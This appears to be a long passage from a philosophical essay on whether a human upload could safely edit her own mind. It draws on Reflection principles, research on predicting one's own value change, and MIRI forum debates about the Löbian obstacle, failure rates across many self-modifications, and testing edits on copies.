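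Less exotic cases work the same way. *Diachronic Rationality* (Maher 1992) uses the example of drinking and driving, where a person seems right to discount in advance any opinions she will form while drunk. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement and had his crew tie him to the mast. An upload might do something similar by giving a friend the only key that permits changes to her code.

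Forgetting is another exception. In an example by William Talbott, also from 1991, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this meal. You will remember only that you have spaghetti about one night in ten, so your later confidence that you ate it tonight will be 10 percent. Knowing this gives you no reason to doubt that you are eating spaghetti now.

Frank Arntzenius's 2003 example bears more directly on uploads. Monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. You are on the mountain path and can see where you are, but when you arrive, you will be only 50 percent confident that you came this way, since you would remember mountains in either case. You lose this knowledge even though the monks never touch your memory, simply because they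 could have. An upload whose memories someone could edit would be unsure of much of her past for the same reason, unless she had a record that she knew no one could alter.

### When Reflection holds

According to Briggs, Reflection follows from the rules of probability if the person is certain of two things:

1. She will respond to whatever she learns in the way that she now thinks right. If she learns B, her new confidence in A will equal her present confidence in A given B. Philosophers call this conditionalization.
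2. Whatever she takes herself to have learned will be true.

LSQ violates the first condition if it simply makes her believe she can fly. It violates the second if it makes her hallucinate evidence, such as a god coming down from the clouds to tell her so. The spaghetti and the road to Shangri-La violate the first condition.

The proof also assumes that she knows her own current degrees of confidence exactly, but even an upload with a flawless log of her mental states could know them only approximately.

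Few people could be certain that they will always respond well to evidence. For everyone else, Briggs derives a second rule, Distorted Reflection:

- Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which she expects her later confidence, if it turns out to be r, to exceed what her evidence will justify. If she expects to be too cautious, D is negative. In Maher's example, a persuasive magician named Persi will tell you how a fair coin landed, and you know that you will believe him completely. You are 90 percent sure that he has seen the coin. If he hasn't, he will guess, with an even chance of being right. If he reports heads, then, the chance of heads is 90 percent plus half of the remaining 10, or 95 percent. You will be 100 percent confident, so D is 5 points, and you should discount your later opinion by that much.

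This rule is a theorem of probability, so it holds for everyone, but it is useful only to someone who can estimate D. Suppose an upload's copy is 95 percent confident in a business plan, and 85 percent of its past plans with that level of confidence succeeded. The upload can then take D to be about 10 points.

D can also be close to zero for a bad reason. An upload might not know whether an edit would make her copy too confident or too cautious, so the errors she expects in each direction cancel out. She would then take the copy's opinions at face value, much as if she trusted it. Briggs treats such a match as luck, because it comes from the upload's ignorance about the copy rather than from confidence in its judgement.

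### Letting a later self decide

Reflection can fail even when the later self judges well. Suppose a key is in box a or box b, and an upload has no idea which. She knows that her copy is 90 percent confident in a if the key is in a, and 80 percent confident in b if the key is in b. She then learns that the copy is 90 percent confident in a. Under Reflection, she would become 90 percent confident too. But the copy has that opinion only when the key is in a, so she should be certain that it is there.

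The copy could reason the same way if it knew exactly what its own opinion was. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an adviser modest if it isn't certain what its own opinions are, and they show that Reflection fails whenever an adviser might be modest. Yet the upload clearly has reason to trust this copy. Wherever the key is, the copy's opinion is more accurate than hers, and if they have to bet on a box, she should let it choose.

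Dorst and colleagues define deferring to someone's opinions as preferring, for any decision you might face, that that person make it for you using their probabilities instead of yours. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

Under an earlier repair of Reflection, people should adopt the opinion that the adviser would have if it learned its own opinion. Dorst and colleagues object that terrible advisers can qualify under this rule. For example, a copy that is always 80 percent confident in the wrong box would qualify, because it could work out where the key was if it learned its own opinion. But a person who let it bet for her before it learned that opinion would lose every time.

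Their own condition, Total Trust, concerns estimates of quantities such as profits. Let E be the upload's estimate and E′ the copy's. For every quantity X and every number t:

- E[X | E′[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

So if she learned that the copy expects an investment to return at least $100, she should expect at least $100 too. To see why delegation requires this, suppose she would expect only $80, and the copy must choose for her between the investment and a sure payment of slightly less than $100. The copy will take the investment whenever it expects $100 or more, but in those cases she would prefer the payment. Dorst and colleagues also prove the converse, that anyone who meets Total Trust will be willing to hand over every decision. They also show that both conditions are equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure. A sequel, *A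 global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023), gives a more direct proof for measures that score all of an adviser's opinions together.

A weaker condition, like the one in the self-trust theorem for logical inductors, covers only your confidence in single statements, and an example from Dorst and colleagues shows that this is not enough for handing over decisions. You give three possible situations probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 percent. A gamble wins 29 points in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so you expect it to lose about a quarter of a point. Your adviser's opinions vary with the situation, but in all three it expects the gamble to gain points and would accept it. You meet the condition for every statement, but by your own estimate you would still be worse off if you let the adviser decide.

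Nobody trusts another person on every question. Dorst and colleagues point out that you can trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather without trusting her about whether your old bananas are still edible. The forum post *local trust* adds that you may do better to let an adviser decide even if you know she is overconfident when she says 75 percent, because her choices can be good even though her probabilities are inaccurate. Similarly, an upload could let her copy choose investments but keep for herself every decision about editing either mind.

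### What a brain edit breaks

When the driver reads the road report, her confidence changes in response to information that depends on the state of the pass, which would not be the case if a technician raised her confidence directly.

The line is not always that clear, because people often learn from experience without being able to state what they have learned. A glimpse of a coat in poor light may make someone 70 percent confident that it is green, even though she cannot put what she saw into words. *Superconditioning* (2024) proposes to count such a shift as a response to evidence if it can be modelled as conditionalization in a more finely divided space of possibilities. Some edits would fail this test. When a person conditionalizes, the levels of confidence she might end up with average out to her current one. If she knows that an edit will raise her confidence from 50 to 90 percent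 whatever the facts are, the average is 90 percent, however finely the possibilities are divided.

Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that scientists in her position usually come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Briggs accepts that the scientist should lower her confidence today, because she expects to encounter real evidence against her hypothesis and to respond to it properly. An upload who expects an edit to fill her with doubt has no such reason to lower her confidence in advance, though the cases look similar.

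Briggs also discusses a change in standards of judgement, the closest thing in ordinary life to a brain edit. Suppose you are undecided about whether God exists and are thinking of enrolling at a university where every professor holds that people may choose what to believe. You expect that studying there would make you 90 percent confident that God exists. If you think studying there would corrupt your judgement, you should ignore the opinion you would form. But Reflection applies if you would learn to notice a kind of evidence that you now miss, and would weigh it in the way you now think is right.

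Edits to an upload can also be sorted by whether they change the evidence she receives or how she weighs it. An edit that improved her hearing would only give her more evidence, while one that made her more easily persuaded by a warm voice would change how she weighs it. Many interesting edits would do some of both, and she might not know how much of each.

An edit that corrects a fault the person knows about is a harder case. Suppose an edit cured the woman who has for forty years underestimated how long every job will take. Her new estimates would differ from those she would now make on the same evidence, so Briggs's first condition fails. She might still prefer to let her edited self plan the work. Dorst and colleagues hold that a change of opinion is genuine learning only if the person would beforehand let the later opinions decide, and her preference meets that requirement, at least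 for questions about schedules. An edit's results can therefore be trustworthy even though the edit is not itself a response to evidence. But she needs separate evidence that the edit would improve her judgement, whereas in ordinary learning the evidence that changes her mind also justifies the change.

### Trusting what one will want

All these accounts of trust concern beliefs. When Dorst and colleagues imagine giving an expert power of attorney, the expert supplies the probabilities, but the person delegating still decides how much each outcome is worth to her. A copy of her that had excellent judgement but no longer cared about her children would pass their test if it used its opinions to serve her goals, but in practice it would serve its own.

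There is no obvious version of Reflection for values. If the driver knows that on Friday she will have good grounds for thinking the pass is closed, she has some reason to think so now, but knowing that an edit would make her want to spend her life counting blades of grass gives her no reason to want that now. Some changes in what people want are more like learning. Someone who finds opera dull may believe that it has something she can't hear yet, and that after a few seasons she would judge its worth better. She trusts her later taste because she thinks it will be a response to the music.

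The philosopher L. A. Paul examined choices of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what they care about most. Her central example is having a first child. Before the birth, a person can't fully know what being a parent will be like for her, so she can't work out how much she would value it. She also can't rely on most parents being glad they had children, because parenthood may have given them the preferences by which they judge it. Paul suggests that a person can still rationally choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who she will become. That may be a good reason to have a child, but as a policy it would justify nearly any change an upload could make to her own mind.

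Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that someone whose values will change should make decisions somewhat as a group would, using a weighted combination of the values of her past, present and future selves. For example, an upload might be able to edit out her love of music and become passionate about chess. Her present self rates life without the edit at 60 and life with it at 20. Her later self will rate her life at 90 if she makes the edit and at 60 if she doesn't. If past selves get no weight and the other two get equal weight, the edit scores 55 and not editing scores 60, so she should not make it. If the later self gets 60 percent of the weight, the edit scores 62 and not editing still scores 60, so she should make it.

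So the answer depends on the weights, and on the assumption that ratings by two such different selves use the same scale. People face this difficulty when they choose careers or emigrate, but they can't set their future satisfaction as they please, as an upload might. She could make a later self that rated counting grass at 100, and if later selves had enough weight, that rating would count strongly in favour of creating that self. If only her present values had any weight, she would refuse every change to them, including any that came from learning to appreciate opera. Value drift, meaning change that a person's earlier self would not have endorsed, is hard to separate from growing up, and people who trust their future values seldom know in advance which they will get.

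### How well people predict their own change

People could still be right to trust their future values if they could predict fairly well how those values will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson argued in *The End of History Illusion* (2013) that they can't. The psychologists recruited most of their participants through the website of a French television show. In the main study, more than 7,000 people aged 18 to 68 filled in a short personality questionnaire. Some, the reporters, also answered as they would have ten years earlier, while others, the predictors, also answered as they expected to ten years later.

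Older participants reported less past change and predicted less future change. But participants predicted less change over the next ten years than people ten years older reported over the last ten (coefficient for predicting rather than reporting = −0.14, p < 0.001). Quoidbach and colleagues found the same pattern for values and preferences. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from then on. In another study, underestimating future change led people to overpay for future chances to enjoy what they currently liked.

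The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, objected in January 2013 that the researchers had compared people's predictions with older people's memories of how much they had changed, rather than following the same people over time. If older people exaggerate how much they have changed since they were 25, the changes that today's 25-year-olds predict will look too small.

The comparison also mixes generations. A woman who was 28 in 2012 may change less by 38 than a woman who was 38 in 2012 had changed since 28, because they lived through different decades. Research on traits gives some support for this concern. Replication Index's *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations in openness between the youngest and oldest generations in a set of survey data, although people whom researchers followed over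 time hardly changed. It concludes that the generations most likely differ because of history, not age. If so, stable averages in ordinary surroundings are a poor guide to how much a copy would change over a subjective century in surroundings no human has lived in.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a different fault. Suppose that a man rates himself 4 out of 7 for being outgoing, and that over any ten years his rating is equally likely to rise or fall by one point. If someone asks him to predict his rating, his best answer is 4, and the researchers will record a predicted change of zero. If someone asks how he used to be, he will correctly remember a 3 or a 5, and they will record a change of one. He seems to underestimate his future change, but neither answer contains a mistake. In general, with c for the current rating, p for the rating ten years away and E for the average over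 the possibilities:

- |c − E(p)| ≤ E|c − p|

The predictors gave something like the left side and the reporters the right side, so we would expect a gap even if nobody was biased.

Berreby, a science journalist who reported the criticism, explained it with questions about tastes. Someone who expects to change a lot might still say no when asked, one at a time, whether her tastes in food, music, hobbies, friends and holidays will change. If each has a 30 percent chance of changing, no is the best answer to each question. But if the chances are independent, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will change. Berreby noted that the objection does not apply to one of the studies, because its volunteers directly compared how much their personality had changed with how much they expected it to change. So the criticism weakens the case for the illusion but does not refute it.

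Later researchers did follow the same people over time. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, compared the life satisfaction people had predicted with what they later reported, using three waves of a survey of American adults. Most people were accurate or had expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied that the analysis relied on averages. If one person's satisfaction rises by two points and another's falls by two, the average stays the same, but both people have changed. Busseri and Harris (2020) answered that the two teams had measured different things, since one considered the direction of change and the other only its size.

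Ellenberg's inequality applies to this exchange too. A person whose satisfaction is as likely to rise as to fall should predict no change, so almost any outcome will be a larger change than she predicted. Measuring only the size of changes will make her look biased when she is merely uncertain. For an upload, though, uncertainty may be bad enough even without bias. If her values are as likely to drift one way as the other, her best guess is that they will stay about where they are now, but she can't infer from that guess how far they may drift.

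People in the Western populations that psychologists mostly study commonly seem to expect less change in themselves than they remember. This tendency extends to values as well as to personality and life satisfaction. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) reports that Americans seem particularly prone to it, so it may not be equally strong everywhere. Life satisfaction and personality are also poor substitutes for values, because someone can lose her religion between 30 and 50 and still be as cheerful and outgoing as before.

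### How far this supports the critics

MIRI's critics pointed out that people manage without proof. They could add that the best theories of trust don't require proof either, or even certainty about one's own opinions. But sensible people trust their later selves only on some questions, allow for the effects of drink and bad memory, and are often unsure what they will want.

People have also learned whom to trust under conditions that an upload could change. Survey participants may have divorced, emigrated or changed their politics between surveys, but nobody altered how their brains learn. Forty years of good decisions may be useful evidence, but only about the brain that made them. If an upload edits the way she learns, she will have no track record with the edited mind, and that mind will be the one judging any record she goes on to build.

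## Is ordinary human judgement reliable enough for a long series of self-modifications?

An upload who edits the way she learns has to judge in advance whether the edited mind will be any good, and she has to judge again before each further edit. Benja Fallenstein and Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2013 about how far a person could get this way.

Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, doubted that the Löbian obstacle mattered for AI. He argued that people predict their own behaviour well enough without running into it, and he had not yet seen an argument that AIs would be different. Another participant in the forum discussion objected that people use rough methods, which often fail. For example, they forget that they will act differently in another mood, and they have never had to predict the effects of radical changes to their own reasoning and motives. Steinhardt did not think this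 was enough to dismiss his example, because people certainly have some way of reasoning about themselves that is at least somewhat reliable. He asked why an AI could not have one too.

### The emulated Steinhardt

Fallenstein answered with a thought experiment. Suppose someone makes a whole brain emulation of Steinhardt, who then starts modifying himself. He wants to become superintelligent while keeping his values, so he can save the world. This takes billions of changes, most of them small. He uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which changes are safe, and that reasoning gradually becomes better than human.

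Fallenstein expected that the emulated Steinhardt would either fail, by ending up with very different values or ceasing to function, or decide not to make a billion changes. He would decide this after thinking very hard about how much confidence each change requires and finding that his reasoning could not provide enough. The only remedy Fallenstein knew of was formally verified proof, which raises the question of whether the Löbian obstacle would return.

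In the second outcome, the emulated Steinhardt would still be himself and would have lost only the chance to become superintelligent. But if there were many uploads, the ones who kept modifying themselves would tend to be those who most overrated their own judgement.

Fallenstein said the Löbian obstacle would seem less important in practice given a convincing case for the opposite view, that an emulation could safely make many changes to itself by ordinary reasoning. Steinhardt did not try to make that case. He replied that their disagreement was not really about the safety of self-modifying emulations. He objected instead that the argument for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract, and that it was unintuitive that human reasoning should run into such an obstacle. He wanted concrete examples, and the ones he knew from his work on AI and program verification counted against the argument.

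Fallenstein then conceded that she did not think ordinary human reasoning should run into the obstacle either, which matters a great deal for uploads. She counted all human reasoning as ordinary except writing out formal proofs in a fixed system and having a computer check them. But she claimed that ordinary reasoning could not reach the confidence that a self-modifying AI would need.

She also guessed that Steinhardt accepted that human reasoning could not safely modify itself, but took its existence as a sign that some similar kind of reasoning would both avoid Löb's theorem and be safe enough for an AI. Steinhardt said this was essentially right, although he would want to add some hedges.

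So neither of them argued that Löb's theorem would stop an emulated person or that such a person could safely make billions of edits. Their agreement is only weak evidence about uploads, since Steinhardt was mainly interested in AI design and said little about emulations.

### John Doe's intuition

Fallenstein had already rejected a similar view in MIRI's interview, when Muehlhauser brought up John Doe, who trusts himself to keep his goals through many self-modifications. She thought John underestimated the problem, for two reasons.

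Nothing people can do to themselves today changes the design of their brains, although those who think ordinary human judgement is reliable enough for a long series of self-modifications often think they modify themselves all the time. The changes they can make are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, which evolution produced with relatively few tweaks over about five million years. A self-improving AI would probably change its own design much more than that.

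Fallenstein made the same point about values. A committed environmentalist may come to think that environmentalism is misguided, but people do not become "triangularists", who believe that everyone has a moral duty to make everyday tools triangular. Changes to the brain's architecture could make such a belief as universal among the edited minds as the condemnation of murder is among humans. So the range of values people have held so far is a poor guide to how far an upload's values might move.

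The second reason was that even if John studied his own brain and reasoned very carefully, he would need extremely high confidence in every step. He might still succeed, perhaps by choosing edits much smaller than the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. But his feeling that he could do it is weak evidence, because he has never tried it.

### How small the risk per edit must be

Suppose that each edit has the same chance p of ruining an upload, that the failures are independent, and that she can't recover from any of them. Then:

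- chance of no failure in n edits = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

For this to be 99 percent, np must be about 0.01. With a billion edits, p must be about one in 100 billion, the figure Fallenstein gave in the interview. With a thousand edits, one in 100,000 is enough.

An upload would also want evidence that her failure rate is below p = 0.01/n, where n is the number of edits she plans to make. If her rate were exactly p, she would have about a 5 percent chance of making 3/p edits without a failure. So to be reasonably sure from her record alone that her rate is below p, she needs about 3/p flawless edits, which is 300n, or 300 times as many as she plans to make.

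| Number of edits planned | Failure rate per edit that gives a 99% chance of no failure | Chance of no failure if the rate is one in 1,000 | Flawless edits needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | practically zero | 300 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | practically zero | 300 billion |

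No one has edited a human mind in this way, so there is no track record. An upload might have other grounds for confidence, such as a good theory of how brains work. But the table shows why a general sense of being careful is not enough. Someone who gets 999 out of 1,000 difficult judgements right has excellent judgement by ordinary standards, but if each mistake were fatal, she would still probably not survive a thousand edits.

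### When failures share a cause

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and they might not be. Suppose each of 1,000 edits has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. If they all have a single cause, so that either every edit fails or none does, the chance is 0.1 percent.

An upload's failures could all come from one flaw in how she judges edits. Suppose she is 99.5 percent sure that her method would never approve a bad edit. Her chance of surviving a billion edits is then at least 99.5 percent, even though she has no separate evidence about any of them. If the method is flawed, it will approve a bad edit sooner or later.

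Yudkowsky's case for proof also depends on failures sharing a cause, because all the proofs in a system rest on the same axioms. But in the thread under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a defender of the research suggested that the eventual solution might not use theorems at all. The question is whether human judgement could also make failures share a cause.

Human mistakes come from both kinds of source. A person who is too easily impressed by clever arguments will be too easily impressed every time. But she may also misread a number on one occasion, or overlook how two particular edits interact. Let s be the chance that her whole method is flawed, and let p now be the chance of a separate slip on each edit even if the method is sound. Her chance of getting through n edits is then about:

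- (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ

With s at 0.5 percent and p at one in a million, she has a 99.4 percent chance of surviving a thousand edits. Over a billion edits she should expect about a thousand slips, so she has practically no chance of surviving them all. An upload could reduce her slips by starting every review from the same well-rested state, but any flaw in that state would then affect every review.

A shared cause of failure also does not lower the reliability she needs. The chance of getting through the whole series is still the product of the chances of getting through each edit, given that all earlier edits went well. For that product to be 99 percent over a billion edits, the risk at each edit must average about one in 100 billion. But a shared cause does change the evidence she needs, because one good reason to think her method is sound can cover every edit. If the failures were independent,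 she would have to establish the safety of each edit separately.

### Steinhardt's martingales

Steinhardt suggested a more flexible way to get a lasting guarantee. He would first try a martingale, a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value always equals the present one, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. If a gambler has 99 chips, bets one at a time on fair coin tosses and stops when she has 100 or none, she has only a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Steinhardt thought such a process could keep the total chance of failure low over extremely long periods, even if every step involved real uncertainty.

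When other participants asked what the random quantity would be, Fallenstein offered an illustration. Imagine the leader of an intergalactic civilisation who controls a share X of the universe's resources, where 0 is nothing and 1 is everything. If X ever reaches 0, it stays there. Suppose the leader finds a strategy under which the expected share never falls. Then at any later time t:

- P(Xₜ > 0) ≥ E[Xₜ] ≥ X₀

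The first inequality holds because X is never more than 1, and the second is the condition on the strategy. So a leader who starts with 99 percent of the resources has at least a 99 percent chance of never losing everything. Steinhardt pointed out that this is correctly called a submartingale, since the expected value may also rise. To apply this to an AI, one would replace the share of resources with some measure of the AI's quality that reaches 0 only in a catastrophe.

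Fallenstein objected that this sounded mostly like a restatement of the goal, since everyone already wanted a positive chance of never failing and the condition included no method for getting it. Steinhardt agreed that it might be a rephrasing but thought a good rephrasing could lead to one. For example, an agent might take a risk only if it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks. Its designers could combine risk and information into a single number and forbid any action expected to raise it.

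Suppose an upload using such a rule puts the total risk of ruin from her planned series of a thousand edits at 1 percent. A preliminary edit would correct a blind spot in how she reviews the others. It has a 0.2 percent chance of ruining her, but if it works, the risk from the rest of the series falls to 0.5 percent. Her total risk with this edit is about 0.7 percent, so she should make it. A fixed limit of one in 100,000 per edit would forbid it, because its risk is 200 times that limit.

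A participant in the thread made a simpler suggestion along these lines, that each stage only has to be sufficiently safer than the one before. If the chances of failure at successive stages are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total chance of failure is less than 2 percent, however many stages there are. Someone replied that it was hard to see why independent risks would fall like this, unless other people solved many problems for the self-modifier in the meantime.

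An upload's risk per edit might fall because her edits might make her better at judging later ones. The risk would not have to fall as fast as in the example. Suppose her first edit has a 1 percent chance of ruining her, the second has half that chance, the third has a third of it, and so on. She would then have about an 81 percent chance of surviving a billion edits. If the risk fell with the square of the number of the edit, so that the second had a quarter of the first's risk and the third a ninth, her chance would be over 98 percent. Both figures assume that her judgement improves. If an early edit made it worse without her noticing, the later risks would rise.

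Steinhardt's rule has a similar weakness. An upload who responds properly to evidence already expects her future estimate of the risk to equal her present one on average, just as the driver's confidence on Friday averages out to her confidence on Monday. So her estimate of her chance of eventual ruin is a martingale under her own probabilities, however inaccurate it is. An edit that made her overconfident would also lower the estimate without lowering the risk. Steinhardt did say that the probabilities should come from a source we have reason to think is well calibrated, but finding such a source is the difficult part for an upload, and the martingale does not help with that.

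Another participant asked where the basic statistical guarantees would come from. Ordinary testing assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, so every change of context would undermine the guarantee. Someone replied that not all statistical tests need such strong assumptions. In MIRI's interview, Fallenstein said that martingales allow slightly larger risks under certain circumstances, but that the AI would still need extremely high confidence on most steps. It could not get this confidence from a large experiment, because the question is whether a change made early on will still have the intended results once the AI is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system.

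An upload who wants only a better memory faces a milder version of this problem, since the mind she is trying to predict will be much like her own. Her predictions become less reliable the more she plans to change herself.

### The argument from evolution

People exist and manage their lives, which might suggest that self-modification is not so demanding. In the thread under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead set out an argument of this kind about AI:

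1. Natural and cultural evolution produced agents, namely humans, who do not stumble over Löbian problems.
2. By analogy, the people who build advanced AI will also produce agents that do not stumble over them, even if MIRI takes no special precautions.
3. So special precautions are unnecessary.

Beckstead also observed that there have been extremely many genetic and cultural changes to how people think. If we regard humanity as a single entity that modifies itself, it has made a huge number of successful modifications. Evolution and culture probably found them by fairly simple search, without sophisticated mathematics. He did not consider the argument decisive, but thought the comparison deserved more attention.

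An upload would not need the analogy in step 2, because she is one of the humans in step 1. She has inherited whatever allows people to reason about themselves without running into the obstacle.

One reply was that evolution never had to solve the problem that worried MIRI. It had to produce creatures that could plan and predict their own behaviour, but not with extremely high reliability. A species can survive even if many of its members badly misjudge themselves. Someone who wrongly trusts himself to stop gambling may lose his winter food and starve, but his neighbours can still have children. But the survival of others doesn't help an upload keep her own values.

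Yudkowsky replied that humans do not make billions of sequential self-modifications, so their existence does not show that human-quality reasoning is good enough for that. Humanity may have gone through billions of changes, but people did not approve most of them in advance by careful reasoning. Natural selection removed the bad ones later, and the people counting the successes today descend from the survivors.

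In a third reply, one participant questioned whether the changes were successful at all, since modern humans would seem monstrous to many pre-modern ones. By their standards, the future has been lost, because humanity had no way to modify itself while preserving their values. A devout twelfth-century peasant might be horrified to learn that most of his descendants never pray. Evolution and culture have kept people alive and capable of reasoning, but an upload who wants to keep caring about the same things also needs a way to preserve its values.

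Beckstead's argument therefore supports the claim, which Fallenstein accepted, that people avoid the Löbian obstacle. It is much weaker evidence that people could edit themselves many times and keep their values.

### Why billions of edits?

A sceptic in the 2013 discussions asked why an AI would need to make billions of self-modifications when humans get by without them. One participant answered that the first advanced AI would almost certainly be imperfect, as nearly all software is. Its makers could improve it at first, but once it was much smarter than them, it would have to improve itself.

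An upload, by contrast, already has a working human mind, so she could make no edits, or make ten and stop. Fallenstein's emulated Steinhardt needed billions of edits only because he wanted to become superintelligent, and an upload who wants to sleep better or learn languages faster doesn't need that many.

She could not review a billion edits at close to a human pace either. At an hour each, they would take her more than 110,000 years of subjective time. Even if she ran at a hundred times normal speed, that would be more than 1,100 calendar years. A thousand edits at a month each would take her 83 subjective years, or about ten calendar months at that speed. So for a person who relies on careful human judgement, a thousand edits is more realistic than a billion, at least until her edits have made her much faster. She would still need a failure rate of about one in 100,000.

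The number also depends on what counts as an edit. A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections between neurons, so an upload who changed a billion of them would alter about one in 100,000. If she did this in a single operation, following one design that she had reviewed once, the calculation would involve one judgement instead of a billion. But that design would be harder to judge than a change to one connection, so she can't make herself safer just by bundling her edits.

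Some edits need hardly any judgement. One participant described an AI that bakes cakes with a robotic arm inside a box, which also contains a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The participant asked whether the module would really veto a proposal by the AI to replace one of its sorting routines with a faster one that produces the same results. An upload could similarly speed up the software that runs her emulation without changing anything she thinks or does, and this would use little of her allowance for risk.

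Steinhardt argued that it may be impossible to work out the consequences of every conceivable modification, but an AI chooses which ones to make and can stick to those that are easy to reason about. An upload could do the same and leave alone any part of her brain that she did not understand.

Fallenstein's answer was an instance of the Vingean principle, since the designer of the first AI can't examine the millionth in detail. Likewise, an upload can choose simple edits for herself. But if they make her smarter, her later selves may choose edits she couldn't have understood, so she has to trust their choices as well as her own.

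### Why should one mistake be fatal?

People often make mistakes about themselves and survive them. One participant remarked that "somewhat reliable" predictions are good enough only if a single failure doesn't ruin all the others. Steinhardt replied that humans go on making correct predictions after getting some wrong. He added that if one wrong prediction could throw an agent into disarray, the agent would probably not function for very long.

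The participant answered that a mistaken prediction about oneself does less lasting damage than a mistaken self-modification. If a man wrongly predicts how he will behave at a party, he may have a bad evening, but his other predictions are unaffected, so he only has to be right on average. A change to how he makes decisions affects every later decision, including whether to make further changes. An upload who made herself slightly too trusting would also be slightly too trusting when she judged the arguments for her next edit.

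Another participant in the thread under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* compared an AI that edits its own code to a person who injects a drug she has just invented. The drug might make her clever enough to invent a better one. But it might also cure her depression by removing her ability to want anything, so she would not want to reverse the change. People have learned which drugs to avoid mostly by seeing how they affect others, which doesn't help with a drug no one has tried. The participant thought that humans have at best "semi-stable" values, and was unsure whether that is a fault.

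The drug comparison does not fit every edit. Beckstead asked about a person who improves her weather-forecasting computer, treating the person and the computer as one system. The participant who gave the drug example considered this more like education. If an upload's new forecasting tool is bad, she will see its forecasts fail and can go back to the old one, because she still wants accurate forecasts. Whether she could detect and undo worse mistakes depends on her tests and backups.

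Mistakes may also do damage gradually, in which case no single edit is fatal and the earlier calculation does not apply. Suppose each edit changes an upload's concern for her children by one millionth of its original strength. If the changes are independent and equally likely to go up or down, they mostly cancel. The typical net change grows with the square root of the number of edits, so after a billion edits it would be about 3 percent of the original strength. But if every edit reduces her concern by that same amount, she will have none left after a million edits.

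If an upload's errors share a cause, gradual damage is worse, because unrelated errors can offset one another. The most dangerous kind of error would be a consistent bias, such as always preferring edits that make her calmer, and she might approve of each small step. When one mistake is fatal, however, she is better off if her failures come together, because all her edits may then succeed.

Even in the biased version, a thousand edits would reduce her concern for her children by only 0.1 percent. If each edit were that small, a person of ordinary judgement could make many of them with little to fear. But no one knows how much a typical brain edit would shift a person's values, and edits large enough to be worth making may shift them by much more than a millionth.

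In MIRI's interview, Fallenstein made a similar distinction between parts of an AI. The AI might rely on experience when it changes its image-processing software, since it can recover from a mistake there. It probably should not rely on experience when it changes the code that checks whether future rewrites will follow the same goals. An engineer could keep those two parts separate, but as far as anyone knows, a human brain has no separate part for reviewing edits to itself. An upload would review them with the same attention, moods and memories she uses for everything else, so an edit meant only to cheer her up could also change which edits she approves next.

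## Could testing, backups and slow change replace proof?

A human brain has no separate part for reviewing edits to itself, but an upload can copy herself, apply the edit to the copy, and let the original, whose judgement hasn't changed, decide whether to keep it. This would help even with the drug that removes a person's ability to want anything, because the original wouldn't have taken it.

A careful upload might proceed like this:

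1. She saves her complete state.
2. She starts two copies from the saved file and edits one of them.
3. She puts both through the same situations. They started out identical, so if she keeps everything else the same, any difference between them comes from the edit.
4. Unedited copies examine the results and judge the edit.
5. If it fails, she discards it. If it passes, the edited copy takes over her life, and she keeps the saved file in case a fault shows up later.
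6. She waits before trying another edit.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) described such experiments on a much larger scale. Experimenters could try different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, or alter its software to imitate drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most alterations to leave the copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. The best copies would become the template for the next generation. He thought the same methods could produce emulations with trustworthy motives, since experimenters could test a copy's loyalties exhaustively, put it in staged situations and observe its software directly.

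The original would base her confidence in an edit on what she has seen her copies do. She doesn't need to prove that the edited copy's reasoning is sound, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

A participant in the 2013 forum discussion made this point about AI using a design called GOLEM (spelled "GOLUM" in the discussion), which the participant described as a tiling agent that works by experiment. It runs its possible offspring in simulation and doesn't need to prove facts about their soundness. It could also sample many environments to look for ones where the old and new programs behave differently. *GOLEM* (Goertzel 2014) presents the design as a structure that could be wrapped around many different AI systems, with a specialised component for estimating probabilities. Goertzel gives what he calls an "informal but careful argument" that such a system may be able to keep its initial goals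 while radically improving its intelligence.

The participant compared MIRI's work to an apocryphal story about an American engineer who ran a $1.5 million programme to develop a pen that writes in space, while his Russian counterpart used a pencil. Someone replied that a pencil could set the spaceship on fire.

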